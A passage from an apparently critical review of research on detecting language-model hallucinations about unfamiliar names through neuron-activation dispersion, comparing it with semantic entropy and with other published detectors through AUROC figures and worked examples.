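For famous athletes, average semantic entropy fell from 0.91 in the 1.5B model to 0.26 in the 11B model, so the larger model contradicted itself less. For invented athletes, it fell from 1.42 to 0.97. Semantic entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, lower than dispersion's AUROC in every model. It also required five answers, while dispersion required only one pass through the prompt. Brzezinka notes that researchers typically use ten or more answers, which might improve the result.

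Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy is better than dispersion at detecting wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But semantic entropy was tested on all 126 athletes, and dispersion only on the 42 famous ones. Among all 126, a method can do well just by detecting unfamiliar names, because the answers about those athletes are nearly always wrong.

A simple calculation shows how well. Consider a score that separates famous athletes from all the others perfectly but carries no information about which answers on famous athletes are right. The 11B model was fully correct on 19 athletes under strict judging. If all answers about obscure and invented athletes count as wrong, there are 84 wrong cases among those athletes and 23 among the famous ones. The score ranks each of the 84 correctly against every right case and does no better than a coin toss on the 23,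 so

AUROC = (84 × 1 + 23 × 0.5) / 107 ≈ 0.89

| Model | Semantic entropy | Perfect familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 7B | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 11B | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A score that predicted correctness only through familiarity would have beaten semantic entropy in all three models. The comparison therefore does not show that semantic entropy works where dispersion fails. Showing this would require testing both on the famous athletes alone.

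### Refusals and the test on Gemma 4

The Bielik models almost never indicated that they lacked information. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Claude Haiku 4.5 found two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have made refusals less likely, but Brzezinka did not test the Bielik models without it.

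Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma 4 E4B did not refuse consistently for any athlete. Brzezinka detected these refusals by searching for set phrases. This method had made mistakes on the Bielik answers, so the exact counts are less certain. The difference between the two model families is still large enough to suggest that training, rather than the prompt alone, explains why the Bielik models rarely refuse.

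Dispersion also separated famous from obscure names in the two Gemma 4 models, with an AUROC, averaged over the four kinds of names, of 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.95 in the larger one. The averages for separating famous from invented names were 0.83 and 0.91. Separation was weakest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. Under strict judging, the Gemma models were fully correct on only 3 and 7 of the 42 famous athletes, so some of these names were probably unfamiliar to them. If dispersion depends on the model's familiarity with a name rather than on the label in the dataset, separation should be weaker for these groups.

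### Why the two directions can both be right

Even if unfamiliar names do spread activity in the Bielik models, this would not contradict the result for harder tasks.

| | Jin and colleagues | Brzezinka |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Residual stream | Gate vector in an MLP block |
| Layer | Last | Best-scoring layer, usually 60 to 70% of the way through |
| Comparison | Easier and harder tasks | Famous and unfamiliar names |
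| Main other difference between prompts | Length and expected answer | Spelling of the name |
| Direction | More concentrated for harder tasks | Assumed to be more dispersed for unfamiliar names |

The concentration of neuron activity does not determine the concentration of the residual stream. Suppose four neurons are equally active and each has the output vector (1, 0, 0, 0). The activity has an effective number of 4, but the combined output has only one nonzero entry, so its effective number is 1. If only one neuron is active and its output vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), the effective number is 1 for the activity and 4 for the output. Unfamiliar input could therefore activate more neurons and still produce a more concentrated final vector.

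Jin and colleagues also found that the relationship reversed in layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where harder problems had slightly less concentrated states. The correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was −0.09 there, compared with 0.27 in the last layer. If the direction can change between layers for the same vector and the same problems, a result from the last layer is weak evidence about gates in the middle of another model.

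Difficulty also differs from unfamiliarity. Multiplying two long numbers is hard for a model even though every digit is familiar. A question about an obscure athlete is simple in form but requires a fact the model may never have learned. A decisive test would measure both vectors in every layer on the same questions and report the direction each time.

### Other ways to measure spread

Earlier detectors of wrong answers also measure some kind of dispersion, and they do not agree on a direction either. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, measured how far the vectors for an answer's tokens lie from their average. If hₜ is the vector at token t, c is the average and T is the number of tokens, the dispersion in one layer is

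(1/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − c‖

Wrong answers had lower dispersion, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems. Dispersion measures the spread between tokens' vectors rather than within one vector. For example, the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10) are each fully concentrated but lie far apart, while two copies of (5, 5) are each evenly spread but identical. Confidence also explained much of the performance in some tests. On MMLU, with a reasoning model based on Llama, the full method, which also measures how vectors change between layers, reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the entropy of the output probabilities.

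*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracked activations over a moving window of tokens and measured how their variance was distributed across directions. For hallucinated text, the variance was more evenly distributed (higher entropy), but the leading directions also had more variance in absolute terms. Both can happen because entropy depends only on each direction's share of the variance. For example, if the variances in two directions rise from 10 and 1 to 20 and 10, the leading one doubles while its share falls from 91% to 67%.

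A classifier trained on these and other features reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.94. However, the hallucination examples were answers to questions unrelated to the passage the model received, while the factual examples were answers to the passage's own question. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise a mismatch between question and passage rather than detect invented facts.

A third kind of spread is across positions in the prompt. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly the vector at each prompt token pointed to a candidate answer. For correct answers, the strength was more concentrated at a few positions, such as the name in the question. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the entropy over positions separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of up to 0.76. This method needs a candidate answer, so it cannot show before the model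 answers whether a name is familiar.

Counting active neurons over a whole answer gives a result closer to Brzezinka's intuition. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B attempt each problem from a mathematics competition 64 times. Correct solutions used fewer different neurons than wrong ones, even when compared after the same number of tokens. The researchers suggest that failed attempts switch strategies more often. The count was also higher when the model was less certain about the next token, so it may partly measure confidence.

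Choosing the solution with the fewest active neurons raised accuracy on two years of the competition from an average of 74.6% to 85.0%, slightly below the 86.7% from a majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same rule lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 58.1%, so fewer active neurons are not a general sign of a correct answer.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined attention heads shared by different prompts for the same task. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. A correct answer can therefore involve more activity in the units that perform the task and less elsewhere, which a single measure of overall concentration could miss.
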